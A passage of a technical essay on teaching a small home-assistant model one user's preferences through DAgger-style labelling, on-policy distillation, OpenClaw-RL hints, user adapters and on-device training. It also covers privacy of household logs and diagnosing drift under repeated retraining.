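Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard analysis. Let T be the number of steps and let each step cost between 0 and 1. If a learner disagrees with the expert at a rate ε in situations the *expert* reaches, its expected total cost can exceed the expert's by as much as

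T²ε

If ε is instead the rate in situations the *learner* reaches, the limit is

uTε

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With ε = 0.01 and T = 20, the first limit is 4 extra mistakes. With u = 1 the second is 0.2, which is what one would expect from 20 separate chances of a 1% error.

The 4 is a worst case. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the growth through the first error. The chance that it comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and a student that never recovers gets that step and every later one wrong. Over 20 steps, this gives an average of about 2.0 mistakes, still ten times the figure for a student that recovers.

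To get a low error rate in the learner's own situations, Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Let the current student act, and record every situation it reaches.
2. Have the expert write down what it would have done in each one.
3. Add these examples to all the earlier ones.
4. Retrain the student on the whole collection, and repeat.

This is close to the nightly loop, with corrected actions as the expert's labels and older lessons mixed in as in step 3.

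However, the guarantee has conditions. The expert has to label every situation, whereas the nightly teacher can label only those where it has worked out what the user wanted. The number of rounds has to grow roughly with uT. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, roughly one shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, which neural networks don't generally have. Most importantly, mistakes have to be repairable. A radiator turned off by mistake is easy to turn back on, so u is small. But if the student switches off the internet router at step 3 and every later command goes through it, even a perfect expert would fail the remaining 17 steps. In the worst case, u is as large as T, and the method loses its advantage over copying demonstrations.

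*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) further weakens the case for DAgger by proving that copying demonstrations can also give errors that grow only in proportion to T. The proof requires an expert that always does the same thing in the same situation, one set of weights for all steps, and the logarithmic loss, which language models already use. In that setting, labelling the learner's own situations can't do better without further assumptions. But the paper's main results also assume that the student can represent the expert's behaviour exactly, which is doubtful when the expert is a frontier model and the student has under a billion weights. Foster and colleagues still expect expert labels on the learner's own situations to help in practice, and consider existing theory too coarse to explain why.

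Experiments by Li and colleagues support that expectation. They trained two small models to fix real software problems, with a 30-billion-weight coding model as the teacher. The table shows the share of problems solved on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of this skill.

| Training | 4-billion-weight student | 8-billion-weight student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| GRPO | 11.6% | 8.2% |
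| Copying the teacher's successful runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| DAgger-style | 27.3% | 29.8% |

GRPO had fewer tasks than the other methods, so its poor result is weaker evidence about the method. Li and colleagues also measured how far the 4-billion-weight student was from its teacher in situations that the student reached. This gap stayed small with DAgger-style training, but with copied demonstrations it shrank and then widened as training went on.

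In their version, the teacher took over some of the turns during data collection, often at first and less often later, so even a weak student's runs reached useful situations. A home assistant would lack this advantage because its nightly teacher never acts. If a new student fails at nearly everything, its first logs will consist mostly of failures, and the teacher will be labelling what to do in situations that have already gone wrong. It therefore makes sense to train the student on general household requests before anyone uses it at home.

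For "make it cosy", T is 1, so both limits are 0.01 (with u = 1) and errors cannot compound. The log is still worth using because it contains this user's requests and this student's mistakes, but the argument about T² applies to long routines and long written reasoning.

### A mark for every token

A corrected action shows the student what to write. On-policy distillation keeps what the student wrote and has the teacher rate each token of it. Let the student's response to a prompt x be the tokens y₁, y₂, and so on. The reverse KL divergence from student to teacher is the average, over responses that the student itself produces, of

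log π(y | x) − log π_T(y | x)

where π_T is the teacher's probability. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithm is a sum and the difference splits into one term per token:

Σ_t [ log π(y_t | x, y_<t) − log π_T(y_t | x, y_<t) ]

with y_<t standing for the tokens before position t. To make this sum smaller, Thinking Machines use the negative of each term as the weight for its token:

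w_t = log π_T(y_t | x, y_<t) − log π(y_t | x, y_<t)

A token gets a positive weight if the teacher assigns it a higher probability than the student does, and a negative weight if the teacher's probability is lower. Strictly, the weight should also account for the token's effect on later tokens, but Thinking Machines leave this out because including it didn't improve their results.

In training, the method takes four steps:

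1. The student writes a response, and the program saves the probability of each token.
2. The teacher reads the prompt and the student's response and returns its own probability for each of those tokens. It doesn't have to write anything, so one pass through the model is enough.
3. The program subtracts the two log probabilities to get w_t.
4. It updates the student's weights, correcting for any change in the student since it wrote the response.

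Suppose the teacher has the user's correction in its prompt, and the student wrote "lights to 30%, heating to 22 °C". The student had a 90% chance of starting with the lights, and the teacher's probability is even higher, so the first tokens get weights near zero. After "30%", the student had a 67% chance of continuing to the heating rather than stopping. The teacher gives that a probability of only 2%, so the token that continues the command gets a weight of log(0.02 / 0.67), or about −3.5. The "22" may get hardly any penalty, because 22 °C is a natural way to finish the command once it has mentioned the heating. Thinking Machines show the same effect in a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan. The teacher penalised the phrases where the student began to treat the puzzle as plain arithmetic, but not the wrong final answer that followed from them.

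A good/bad verdict doesn't show where a response went wrong. It carries at most one bit of information however long the response is, and an average of 0.72 bits for a student that is right 80% of the time. Token probabilities provide one number per token, so the amount of feedback grows with the length of the response. To measure the benefit, Thinking Machines trained a model on mathematics by reinforcement learning, then used the result to teach a fresh copy of the original model through distillation. The copy caught up in under 10 training steps, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of distillation, because reinforcement learning had to discover the solution that the copy was then taught. Thinking Machines also cites figures from the Qwen team, in which reinforcement learning raised a model's score on a mathematics test from 55.0%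 to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it from 55.0% to 74.4% in 1,800.

The difference is much smaller for a six-token lighting command. The command gets six numbers instead of one, but a corrected action would also have fixed the problem.

Reverse KL also can't teach an action that the student never tries, because the teacher rates only what the student writes. If this user's idea of cosy is a particular reading lamp on its own, and the student has never used that lamp alone, the teacher has no such response to rate. Thinking Machines therefore use ordinary fine-tuning first to make new behaviour possible, then distillation to refine it.

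Li and colleagues point out that the method also requires the teacher's internal scores for each token, which makes it impossible with closed models such as GPT and Gemini. A household can still buy verdicts and corrected actions from a closed model, but to get token probabilities it needs a teacher with downloadable weights or a service that returns them.

The two models also have to divide text into the same tokens and give them the same ID numbers. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* describes an implementation, in the Miles training framework, that sends the teacher the ID numbers of the student's tokens and gets back a probability for each. If number 5,012 is "heat" for the student and a comma for the teacher, comparing their probabilities is meaningless. In practice, both models therefore usually come from the same family.

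In LMSYS's test, the teacher had learned to solve mathematics problems with much shorter reasoning than the student used. Distillation cut the student's responses from about 18,600 tokens to mostly between 5,500 and 6,700, and its score rose from 0.85 to 0.89, even though the training didn't reward right answers. So the method can transfer habits as well as skills, which is useful because much of what a personal assistant has to learn is habit.

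### Votes and hints together: OpenClaw-RL

OpenClaw-RL, which Wang and colleagues built for the open-source personal assistant OpenClaw, combines a verdict with token probabilities. A judge model reads the assistant's output and what came next, either the user's reply or the result of a software command, and votes +1 for good, −1 for bad or 0 for ambiguous. When there are several votes, the majority counts.

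The judge's instructions assign −1 to a request to redo, change or rephrase something, and +1 when the user moves on or a command returns no error. The +1 rule is generous, since Kongsilp's most careful judge treated moving on as unclear, and a command that sets an alarm for the wrong day also returns no error.

The judge then decides whether the reaction contains a usable correction, which a reply like "thanks" does not. If the user says "no, just the lights", the judge would write a short hint such as "change only the lights when this user asks for a cosy room". The program adds the hint to the original prompt and computes how likely the teacher model would have been to produce each token of the student's response. In the basic design, the teacher is the same model as the student, but with the hint in its prompt.

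The two signals go into one loss for each token:

L = w_RL × L_votes + w_OPD × L_hints

Both weights are 1. The vote part is GRPO with only one response per prompt, so the vote replaces the comparison between responses. Where the judge found no correction, only the vote part applies.

The hint part looks at more than the token the student wrote. At each position it takes the student's four likeliest tokens and gives each token v the weight

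A_v = q_v × clip(log π_T(v) − log π(v), −1, +1)

where q_v is the student's probability for v relative to the other three. The clipping limits how hard any single token can push. The −3.5 in the "cosy" example would become −1. Wang and colleagues found that hints could change some token probabilities enormously, and that without clipping the model's answers grew longer and longer in one of their tests. A further limit keeps any token's probability from moving too far in one update.

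They also have the judge write three candidate hints. The program compares the student's four most likely tokens with and without each hint, and keeps the hint with the most overlap. Training is unstable when a hint would turn the answer into something the student would never say. A 32-billion-weight student adapted in about 12.5 sessions when hints were chosen by overlap, compared with 16.1 when they were chosen at random. But overlap doesn't measure whether a hint is right, so the rule may well select a vague hint over an accurate one that requires a big change.

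Wang and colleagues tested the system on three users simulated by a language model, all working on school mathematics. A student wanted homework answers without the marks of AI writing, such as bold text and numbered lists. A teaching assistant wanted grading comments of at least 100 tokens, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. No user stated a preference in the opening message. They counted the assistant as adapted once its first response suited the user in three sessions in a row. The table gives the average number of sessions this took over five runs with a 4-billion-weight model.

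| Method | Three users train one model | Each user trains a separate model |
|---|---|---|
| Votes and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Votes only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0, a memory system | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee, a memory system | 14.9 | 15.1 |

The combined loss beat each of its parts in both columns. Hints alone were the slowest method by far. A hint carries far more information than a vote, but many reactions contained no usable correction, so only a few responses received hints, while nearly all received votes.

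The right-hand column is the relevant one for an assistant that serves one person, and there training had no real advantage over keeping notes (15.0 sessions against 15.1). Training did better only when three people shared the weights. Wang and colleagues suggest that the three preferences were related for the model, but pooling also provides more examples for every session each user has, which alone could explain part of the difference. The preferences also applied to different jobs, so they hardly conflicted. Two people who disagree about "cosy" would be a harder test. Training does avoid the longer prompts that a memory system needs.

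All three preferences were simple enough for a program to check, and one line in a notes file could have stated any of them. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about subtler habits. It also ran on eight graphics processors, which few homes have.

A bigger judge made little difference, with an average of 12.3 sessions for an 8-billion-weight judge and 12.5 for a 4-billion-weight one. The comparison is rough, because Wang and colleagues elsewhere report 10.3 rather than 12.5 for what looks like the same arrangement. The result is plausible for this task, since noticing that somebody has asked for fewer bullet points doesn't take a large model. Size may still matter when the user reacts sarcastically or hasn't noticed the mistake.

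### When the teacher knows too much

OpenClaw-RL assumes that a model teaches better with hindsight than without it. This is hard to dispute when the model is choosing a verdict or writing a corrected action, but the evidence is mixed when it is supplying token probabilities.

In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (July 2026) tested on-policy self-distillation on five models that reason at length before they answer. Each model learned from a copy of itself whose prompt also included the full solution to the mathematics problem. All five got worse on competition problems. The smallest, with 1.7 billion weights, fell from 37.2% to 30.8%, a relative drop of 17%, while the least affected model lost less than one percentage point.

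Distillation itself did not cause the drop. When the same 1.7-billion-weight student learned from an 8-billion-weight teacher that was given only the problem, its score rose to 39.2%. When that teacher was also given the solution, the student's score was 35.0%, below its starting score.

The likely reason is that a teacher given the solution discourages expressions of doubt. Kaur and colleagues scored the same student responses with and without the solution in the teacher's prompt. With the solution, the teacher gave strongly negative weights to "but", "wait" and "maybe", even in a response that went on to reach the right answer. The trained student then wrote "wait" 2.5 times per thousand tokens instead of 3.9, and its reasoning became shorter. It had learned to express less doubt, as the teacher did, but without having the solution. Kaur and colleagues say they haven't proved that this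 caused the lower scores.

The damage was greatest when models could reason for tens of thousands of tokens, and a full solution did more harm than the final answer alone. Two models without long reasoning improved slightly on a number puzzle. These results are fairly reassuring for simple household commands, such as turning on a light. The commands are short, the student may not reason at all before acting, and a one-line hint is closer to a final answer than to a full solution. An assistant that plans a week's shopping is closer to the models that got worse.

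The content of the hindsight also differs. The solution to one mathematics problem is of little use for the next, but a lasting preference such as "This user means only the lights" also applies to later requests, so a student can absorb it into its weights and use it without the hint. A hint should leave out temporary facts, such as the sleeping guest from the previous section. Kaur and colleagues didn't test hints about lasting preferences.

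Shrestha and Tessier (2026), in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, question whether students learn from the extra information at all. They trained an 8-billion-weight model with its long reasoning switched off, using a copy of itself as the teacher. With the correct solution in the teacher's prompt, the average score on four mathematics tests rose from 35.6 to 59.5. With the solution to a *different* problem, it rose to 67.6. Much of the gain evidently did not depend on the solution's content, and may have come from bringing out reasoning the model could already do.

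The same thing could happen with a home assistant. It might improve after a month of hints only because training made it more careful in general, and the developer would credit the hints. The developer can check this with little extra work by training a second adapter on the same log with the hints shuffled, so that the correction about "cosy" is paired with a request for the kitchen timer. If that adapter does just as well, the student hasn't been learning what this user wants.

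## Fitting the small model to one person

Suppose the student makes two mistakes. When the user asks for the kitchen light, it sends a badly formed command and nothing happens. When the user says "make it cosy", it turns up the heating, and the user replies "no, just the lights". The teacher labels both actions bad, but only the heating mistake has anything to do with this particular user. Sending a valid command for the light is general competence, which the student could learn from anybody's log, because anyone who asks for the kitchen light wants it to come on. Leaving the heating alone is a preference, and another user might want it turned up.

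The word "bad" covers both cases, so the teacher should also record which kind of mistake it found. It can diagnose the broken command from the device's error message without knowing anything about the user, so that lesson could improve a model shared by all households. Lessons about preferences belong in the user adapter, because the teacher can identify a preference only from the user's own behaviour. Some requests involve both. To "dim the lights a little", the student must know how to send a brightness command and how much this user means by "a little".

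### How a teacher pulls the student towards the average user

Suppose most people who ask for a cosy room like some extra heat, and the teacher has only this general knowledge. It reads a month's log with ten "cosy" requests. Each time, the student only dimmed the lights, which was what this user wanted. The user said "perfect" on three evenings and nothing on the other seven. The teacher accepts the student's action on the three evenings, but on the seven it marks the heating as missing and writes a corrected action that includes it.

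The student now trains on three lessons with only the lights and seven with both lights and heating. The copying loss is lowest on average when the student's probabilities match the proportions in the lessons. With enough training, the student would therefore turn up the heating 70% of the time for a user who never wants that. Each of the seven labels would be a sensible guess about a stranger, and a more capable teacher might make the same guess with more confidence.

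Gwern Branwen argues in *Guardian Angels* (2026) that commercial chatbots have a similar problem, because preference training fits one model to many people's choices and tends to treat their disagreements as noise. Branwen cites a simple summarisation task on which people disagreed with one another up to 35% of the time.

The teacher could avoid the damage by labelling silence "unclear", but then it would learn nothing from seven of the ten evenings. To use them, it needs information about the user.

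### What the teacher needs to know about the user

A profile holds fairly stable facts about the user, such as working nights or living with a small child. It helps the teacher interpret odd requests, though language-model judges tend to treat too many of these facts as relevant. Past corrections are better evidence, because they are the user's own words about something the student did. Before judging a "cosy" request, the teacher should look up what the user said about earlier ones.

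Corrections cover only situations that have already happened. For new ones, the teacher needs hypotheses, meaning written guesses about what the user wants in general. After a single "no, just the lights" in a room at 20 °C, at least three would fit:

- "Cosy" means the lights and nothing else.
- The user doesn't want extra heating when the room is already warm.
- The user never wants the assistant to touch the heating unasked.

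All three predict the same reaction on the next mild evening, but they differ on a January night when the living room is at 16 °C and the user says "it's freezing, make it cosy". A teacher that kept only one would label that night with more certainty than a single correction justifies. The teacher should keep all three until the user's behaviour rules some out, and it shouldn't count its own earlier judgements as evidence for any of them.

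### One adapter for the task and one for the person

The split between competence and preference can also be built into the weights. Geyko and colleagues use an existing two-stage design. A developer first trains a task adapter on records from many users and merges it into the base model by adding the product BA to the frozen matrix W. This produces an ordinary model that can do the task. A user adapter is then trained on top of that model with one person's history. For a home assistant, the task adapter would cover lamps, thermostats and the format of commands, and the user adapter would cover what that person means by "cosy". Only the first stage needs other people's data, and it can run once on a server.

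On a benchmark of personal predictions, most of the improvement came from learning the task. In one test, the model predicts which tag a particular person would give a film. The base model was right 27.8% of the time when its prompt included the most relevant items from that person's history. With a task adapter and no information about the person, accuracy was 46.8%, and adding the history to the prompt raised it to 54.7%.

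Geyko and colleagues tested the user adapters separately, with a different prompt and on 100 people with long histories, so the scores aren't comparable with those above. Accuracy on film tags rose from 36.1% to 48.8% over all test questions. The average gain per person was only 3.0 points, because the people with the most questions also gained the most. In a repeat of the test on a phone, users with fewer than 100 records gained between 0 and 4 points on average, and the eight users with more records gained 17. Scores on news tasks improved by about a point or less.

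As a control, they also trained each person's adapter on somebody else's history. Over all questions, this gained 1.2 points, compared with 12.7 for the person's own history, so most of the overall gain was personal. Counted per person, it gained 1.0 of the 3.0 points. A household that gives 40 commands a day produces more than 100 records in three days, but "turn on the kitchen light" contains much less information about a person than a film tag does.

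### Learning from the user's next message

Those histories contained the right answers because each person had chosen the tags, whereas a household log mostly contains reactions. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) train a model directly on reactions, without a judge or a second model.

Let x be the conversation so far, y the student's response and o the user's next message. The program gives the same model the same request again, but adds o to the prompt as a future message that should guide the answer. Each token of the old response then gets the training weight

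A_i = log π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) − log π(y_i | x, y_<i)

This is the token weight from on-policy distillation, except that the teacher is the student itself, given the user's follow-up message as hindsight. Here the raw message goes into the prompt, whereas OpenClaw-RL first has a judge turn it into a hint. In one example, the user asks for a more formal version of an email, and "Hey", "Quick" and "Just" get strongly negative weights. If the user follows the email with an unrelated arithmetic question instead, the weights stay close to zero but are sometimes slightly positive, so a change of subject can count as weak approval.

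Kleine Buening and colleagues also connect the weights to what the user secretly values, under assumptions that they call highly stylised. Let r(x, y, o) be the hidden reward when message o follows response y. Suppose the user picks messages with probability

p(o | x, y) = p(o | x) × exp(r(x, y, o)) / Z(x, y)

where p(o | x) is the message's probability before anyone has seen the response, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose also that the model updates on the message exactly as Bayes' rule prescribes, so that

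π(y | x, o) / π(y | x) = p(o | x, y) / p(o | x)

Taking logarithms and averaging over the messages the user might send gives

average of log[π(y | x, o) / π(y | x)] = r(x, y) − log Z(x, y)

with r(x, y) as the average reward. Training on the weights would then seem to maximise the user's hidden reward, apart from a correction term.

The correction term depends on the response, so it can cancel the reward. Under the same assumptions, the left-hand side is a KL divergence that measures how much the response changes what the user is likely to say. Suppose the student is equally likely to take either of two actions. After one, the user says "lovely" 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time, and after the other the percentages are reversed. Both actions then get 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2, or 0.37, although the user loves one and hates the other. A real language model does better than this because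 it treats "no" as an instruction, not just as evidence of what it had said. The case for the method therefore depends on the experiments.

For the general test, Kleine Buening and colleagues used 14,000 conversations between real people and older OpenAI models. Previous researchers had selected these conversations because they contained feedback. The 8-billion-weight model improved slightly on all five main measures. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, which tests how well a model answers open requests, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. A 4-billion-weight model went from 37.9% to 46.1% on the same test but lost 1.2 points on difficult mathematics and coding prompts. With randomly chosen conversations, the larger model gained only 1.4 points on AlpacaEval.

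When the smaller model instead learned to copy the logged answers and ignore the users' reactions, its AlpacaEval score fell to 18.9%. Some of the answers came from weaker models, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. But all these results pool data from thousands of users, so they concern general competence and average taste.

Language models played the users in the personal tests. One simulated user wanted short, casual summaries suitable for beginners. After 50 interactions, a judge preferred the trained 4-billion-weight model to the original in over 85% of comparisons, and after 200, in over 95%. Training matched or slightly beat putting the full description of the user's tastes in the original model's prompt. Results were similar for simulated users with other combinations of tastes. These findings are close to OpenClaw-RL's result for single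 users, where training and notes did equally well.

In another run, the user's preferences switched from concise and casual to detailed and professional after 250 interactions, and the model soon adapted. An 8-billion-parameter model learned three compatible preferences one after another, with 500 interactions for each, and retained the earlier ones.

The speed depends on an unusually helpful simulated user, who commented on the relevant preference after every response. If "cosy" comes up once a week, 50 comments take almost a year. The judge was also instructed to ignore factual correctness, so these tests couldn't detect a model that became more pleasant but less accurate. The preferences tested were either compatible or completely reversed, whereas real ones often depend on the situation. For example, a user may want bright lights for cooking and dim ones for a film.

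A very small student has a further problem, because it has to interpret the user's message by itself. Kleine Buening and colleagues found less consistent gains in their weaker models and suggest that the method works best when the model can reliably use the user's message. A larger teacher, run nightly, could compute the hindsight probabilities instead if it divides text into the same tokens as the student.

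### Writing down hypotheses about the user

Training on raw reactions leaves no readable record of what the student has learned about the person. Hwang, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization*, add one in four steps:

1. The program splits the user's history into chunks, and the model writes hypotheses for each chunk, with a confidence from 1 to 5.
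2. The model compares the four newest sets of hypotheses with a refined list that covers everything older. It merges repeats, resolves conflicts and drops guesses that the evidence no longer supports.
3. The student and the teacher, which are again the same model, both get the new list in their prompts. The teacher also gets the user's next message.
4. Training moves the student's token probabilities towards the teacher's.

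The teacher and student both have the list, so the teacher's advice depends less on information the student lacks, which was the problem with full solutions in the previous section. Comparing several sets at once also helps. When the model instead kept a single list and edited it after each chunk, early mistakes carried forward and recent events overwrote older preferences that still held. That version did worse than plain self-distillation in three of nine comparisons, while the full method did better than plain self-distillation in eight.

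The advantage is usually a few points. In one test, the model predicts which flight a person will choose, based on that person's earlier choices. The table gives the results for a model with 9 billion weights.

| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Untrained model with the raw history | 41.7% |
| Untrained model with its own hypotheses | 46.8% |
| Untrained model with a trained model's hypotheses | 53.6% |
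| Self-distillation on the raw history | 74.4% |
| Self-distillation with hypotheses | 76.0% |

Training made by far the largest difference, but this was one model trained on the histories of 624 people. Much of the jump from 41.7% to 74.4% therefore probably comes from a general skill at inferring preferences from choices, which could benefit any user. Another test supports this reading. It uses personal details scattered over many conversations, and the trained models did about as well for new users as for the 300 in the training data. The models seem to have learned in training how to use such details, which they got from the prompt.

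The test closest to fitting a model to one person used a simulated user who gave feedback on writing style over 250 interactions. The 9-billion-weight model beat its untrained version 89.0% of the time with plain self-distillation and 90.3% with hypotheses. Keeping a summary of the conversations alongside the hypotheses raised the win rate to 92.1%.

A written list has advantages that these scores don't measure. The user can delete an entry such as "never wants the heating on", and another model can use the list, as the third row of the table shows. That would help when the household changes its base model, since an adapter doesn't simply carry over. Hwang and colleagues warn that the guesses can be wrong, outdated or too general. They also warn against treating a user's approval as evidence that a statement is true.

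### When one person's log is too short

A new household has almost no history to train on. In *Towards On-Device Personalization* (Zhong, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a larger model in the cloud writes extra examples. The user uploads past inputs and outputs, and for each input the cloud model writes five new ones with a similar meaning. If the output is a choice from a fixed list, such as a film tag, the new examples keep the user's choice. If it is free text, such as a headline, the cloud model also writes a new output. Filters remove examples whose meaning has changed, whose wording has barely changed or whose length is unusual. The device then trains on the remaining examples and the real history.

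For the 100 most active users, training on the real history alone gave 24.3% accuracy on film tags. Adding all the synthetic examples raised accuracy to 36.0%, and adding only the filtered ones raised it to 39.1%. For 100 randomly chosen users, the filtered examples raised it from 7.2% to 21.7%. The small model had scored only 1.7% before any personal training, so part of these gains may have come from learning to give a valid tag. The "cloud" model had just 3 billion weights, so a frontier model might write better examples. The training ran on a workstation, and it might be harder on a real device.

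Free text improved less. Scores for shared words, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.106 to 0.120 for headlines and from 0.375 to 0.382 for paper titles. A likely reason is that the cloud model wrote each new output from the task instruction and the new input, without seeing the user's own example. Its outputs are in its own style, which pulls the student back towards the average user.

The home version should therefore reword the request and keep this user's target. For example, it can pair "Make it nice and snug" with "lights to 30%". Inventing new requests and letting the cloud model answer them would teach the small model the cloud model's preferences rather than the user's. Even rewording has risks, since this user might use "snug" to ask for more heat.

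### Training on a phone

Once the examples are ready, the user adapter can train on the user's device. Geyko and colleagues repeated their film-tag experiment on an iPhone 17 Pro, and the gain over all questions was 12.0 points, compared with 12.7 on a server. The median history had 36 records, and half of the 100 adapters took three minutes or less to train. A 3-billion-weight model used about 4.1 GB of memory when training on texts of 1,024 tokens, but iOS shut down an 8-billion-weight model at 512 tokens.

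Training on long histories was much harder. Heat roughly halved the phone's speed within 40 minutes, and every schedule with pauses got less done per hour than training straight through. Training on a history of 987 product reviews drained a full battery a little over halfway through. One night's household lessons would be far smaller than that history.

*MobileFineTuner* (Geng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested nightly training with 28 university students. For three months, the students wore smartwatches that recorded their steps, sleep and heart rate, and their phones trained a model with half a billion weights. GPT-5.5 wrote question-and-answer templates with blanks for the numbers. Each phone filled in the blanks from its owner's records, which produced 8,000 training examples per student without uploading the raw data.

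Training was slow here too. In a separate test on an iQOO phone, the same software took 107 seconds for each training step of eight short examples. At that rate, one pass through 8,000 examples would take about 30 hours, or several nights.

At the end of the study, GPT-5.5 scored answers to five kinds of health question, and the trained models beat the untrained one on all five. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from training on each student's own records. The training examples had the same form as the desired answers, so an adapter trained on another student's records might have scored nearly as well, and Geng and colleagues report no such control. The examples also came from watch data and templates, and included no judgments of past actions. The study is good evidence that phones can train models overnight for months, but it didn't test learning from users' reactions.

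### What leaves the house

How much of the log gets out depends on what the large model does and where it runs.

| Arrangement | What leaves the house |
|---|---|
| A cloud teacher labels the log | Requests, actions, reactions, times and device states, plus any profile or hypotheses the teacher uses |
| A cloud model writes personal examples (Zhong and colleagues) | Past inputs and outputs |
| Several homes train one model together | Numbers computed from each log during training |
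| A cloud model writes blank templates (Geng and colleagues) | Nothing about the user |
| The teacher runs at home | Nothing |

Geyko and colleagues cite work showing that an attacker can reconstruct the original inputs even if only the numbers from training are sent. Zhong and colleagues suggest uploading a short profile in place of the raw text, or adding random noise so that the server can't recover the history. A short profile can still be harmful, because a single line saying that the house is empty from eight to six could be more useful to a burglar than the rest of the log.

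A home system could also upload less by using ordinary software to handle device errors and plain commands locally, leaving perhaps three or four puzzling entries a night for the cloud teacher. But the teacher needs earlier corrections to judge those entries for this user, so tailoring its judgements more closely means uploading more personal data.

### Asking the user

*Guardian Angels*, Branwen's proposal for a large model that emulates one user's values and preferences, would get the labels from the user instead. The model would train on everything the user has written, keep updating its weights, and query the user whenever its uncertainty is high. It would learn permanently from each answer. The user has the expert's role in DAgger and, unlike a nightly teacher, doesn't have to infer the preference from a log.

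The questions matter because daily life is repetitive, so a log of it soon stops adding information. Suppose the three hypotheses about "cosy" have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Another mild evening with dimmed lights and a happy user fits all three equally well, so it doesn't help the teacher choose between them. The answer to one well-chosen question could identify the right hypothesis, providing up to 1.5 bits of information.

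Branwen adds that errors can shrink exponentially when the questions are chosen, but only with the square root of the amount of data when examples arrive at random. For example, to find the brightness below which a user considers a room too dim, an assistant could halve the possible range with each answer. Seven answers would narrow it from 100 percentage points to less than one. A student that always chose 30% would never find that threshold, however long its log. Real answers are noisier than this, and Hwang and colleagues note that people aren't always aware of their preferences.

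The system would decide when to ask questions by checking where several versions of the model disagree. Branwen expects many questions at first, then a few hard ones a day. Branwen advises budgeting more than $1,000 a month and not letting a fondness for local models limit quality. The proposal has no results yet. In summer 2026, Branwen was exploring a first prototype, to be trained on Branwen's own writing.

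The argument for asking is strong because no teacher can infer a preference that the log doesn't reveal. The argument against small local models is weaker for a household. Labeling a home's log with one of the strongest public models costs about $12 a month at the prices given earlier, roughly an eightieth of Branwen's minimum. The extra money may be well spent for a researcher who wants help with essays, one of the proposal's intended users, but it makes little sense for choosing lamp settings.

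Branwen shares the worry about privacy but prefers dedicated cloud machines with encrypted connections and hardware that can prove which software it is running. Data held by a company has weak constitutional protection in the United States, but home computers break, thieves and relatives can get at them, and few people want to maintain a server. The phone experiments partly address these objections, since a phone can train an adapter without its owner managing a server, though it can't run a frontier teacher. A stolen adapter for lamps and heating would also expose much less than a model trained on all of somebody's email.

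The student should also account for the user's time. Suppose answering a question takes ten seconds and undoing an unwanted heating change takes five. Even if the student has a 50% chance of being wrong, acting takes only 2.5 seconds of the user's time on average, and the user's reaction still provides the label, so the student should act. But if a wrongly set alarm loses the user an hour, even a 1% chance of error loses 36 seconds on average, so the student should ask.

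A teacher that runs nightly can collect unclear entries so that one question covers several of them. If it has labelled five "cosy" evenings unclear for the same reason, the assistant can ask once the next day: "When you say cosy, should I always leave the heating alone, or only when it's already warm?" The answer may settle all five entries, and the teacher can then turn them into training examples.

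## Drift under repeated retraining

Suppose the assistant worked well in March. When the user said "make it cosy", the student dimmed the lights and left the heating alone, and the user said "lovely". By June, half of the cosy evenings end in a complaint. Developers call this drift, but the word covers four different changes:

- The user's wishes have changed, and perhaps the user now wants the heating too.
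- The student has forgotten something it could do in March.
- Somebody has replaced the teacher or rewritten its instructions.
- Somebody has replaced the base model under the user adapter.

All four can happen even when every label is correct. For example, the old teacher may have written the corrected action as "lights to 30%", while the new one writes "lights to 30% over five seconds". Both are reasonable, but a student trained on both will mix them. The next section covers declines caused by wrong, scarce or lopsided lessons.

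### Telling the four changes apart

To find the cause, the developer should vary one part of the system at a time. This requires March copies of the student, its base model and the teacher's instructions, plus perhaps fifty log entries with the user's reactions and the teacher's verdicts.

| Suspected change | Check | Result if the suspicion is right |
|---|---|---|
| User's wishes | Compare the user's reactions to the same action in March and June | Dimming only the lights got "lovely" in March and gets "and the heating?" in June |
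| Forgetting | Give March's requests to both students, on the same base model | March's student dims only the lights, and June's also turns up the heating |
| Teacher | Give March's complete entries to both teachers | The verdicts differ on identical entries |
| Base model | Put the same adapter on both bases, or compare the two complete models if it doesn't load | The actions differ before any new training |

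A teacher's verdicts can vary from run to run, so the developer should run each teacher twice to see how much variation is normal. If the old teacher is no longer available, the developer can use its stored verdicts instead.

June's student may also differ from March's because it has correctly learned something new. *WASP* (Xie, Liao and colleagues, 2026) separates this from forgetting. The study created artificial users who like or dislike four film genres, then gave the model a second batch of ratings that confirmed some preferences, reversed others and left the rest unmentioned. In the house, a new failure on a request that hasn't come up since March points to forgetting. If the user has recently asked for something different and the student still gets the request wrong, that means it is adapting too slowly.

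### How a lesson damages another skill

*Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho et al., 2026) treats forgetting as a change in a model's outputs on earlier data. A toy student with three weights shows how this happens. The student adds up the weights that apply to a request, and the logistic function converts the sum to the probability of turning up the heating. The weight w₁ applies to any request for comfort, w₂ to requests that include "cosy", and w₃ to requests that include "cold". All three start at 1, so "make it cosy" and "I'm cold" both score 2, which gives an 88% chance of heating.

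1. The user refuses the heating on a cosy evening, and the resulting lesson gives "make it cosy" a target score of −2.
2. Only w₁ and w₂ contributed to that score. It has to fall by 4, so training lowers each of them by 2.
3. The lower w₁ also reduces the score for "I'm cold" from 2 to 0, and the chance of heating falls from 88% to 50%.
4. No lesson mentioned "I'm cold", so the loss didn't register the damage, and the next night's training starts from the damaged weights.

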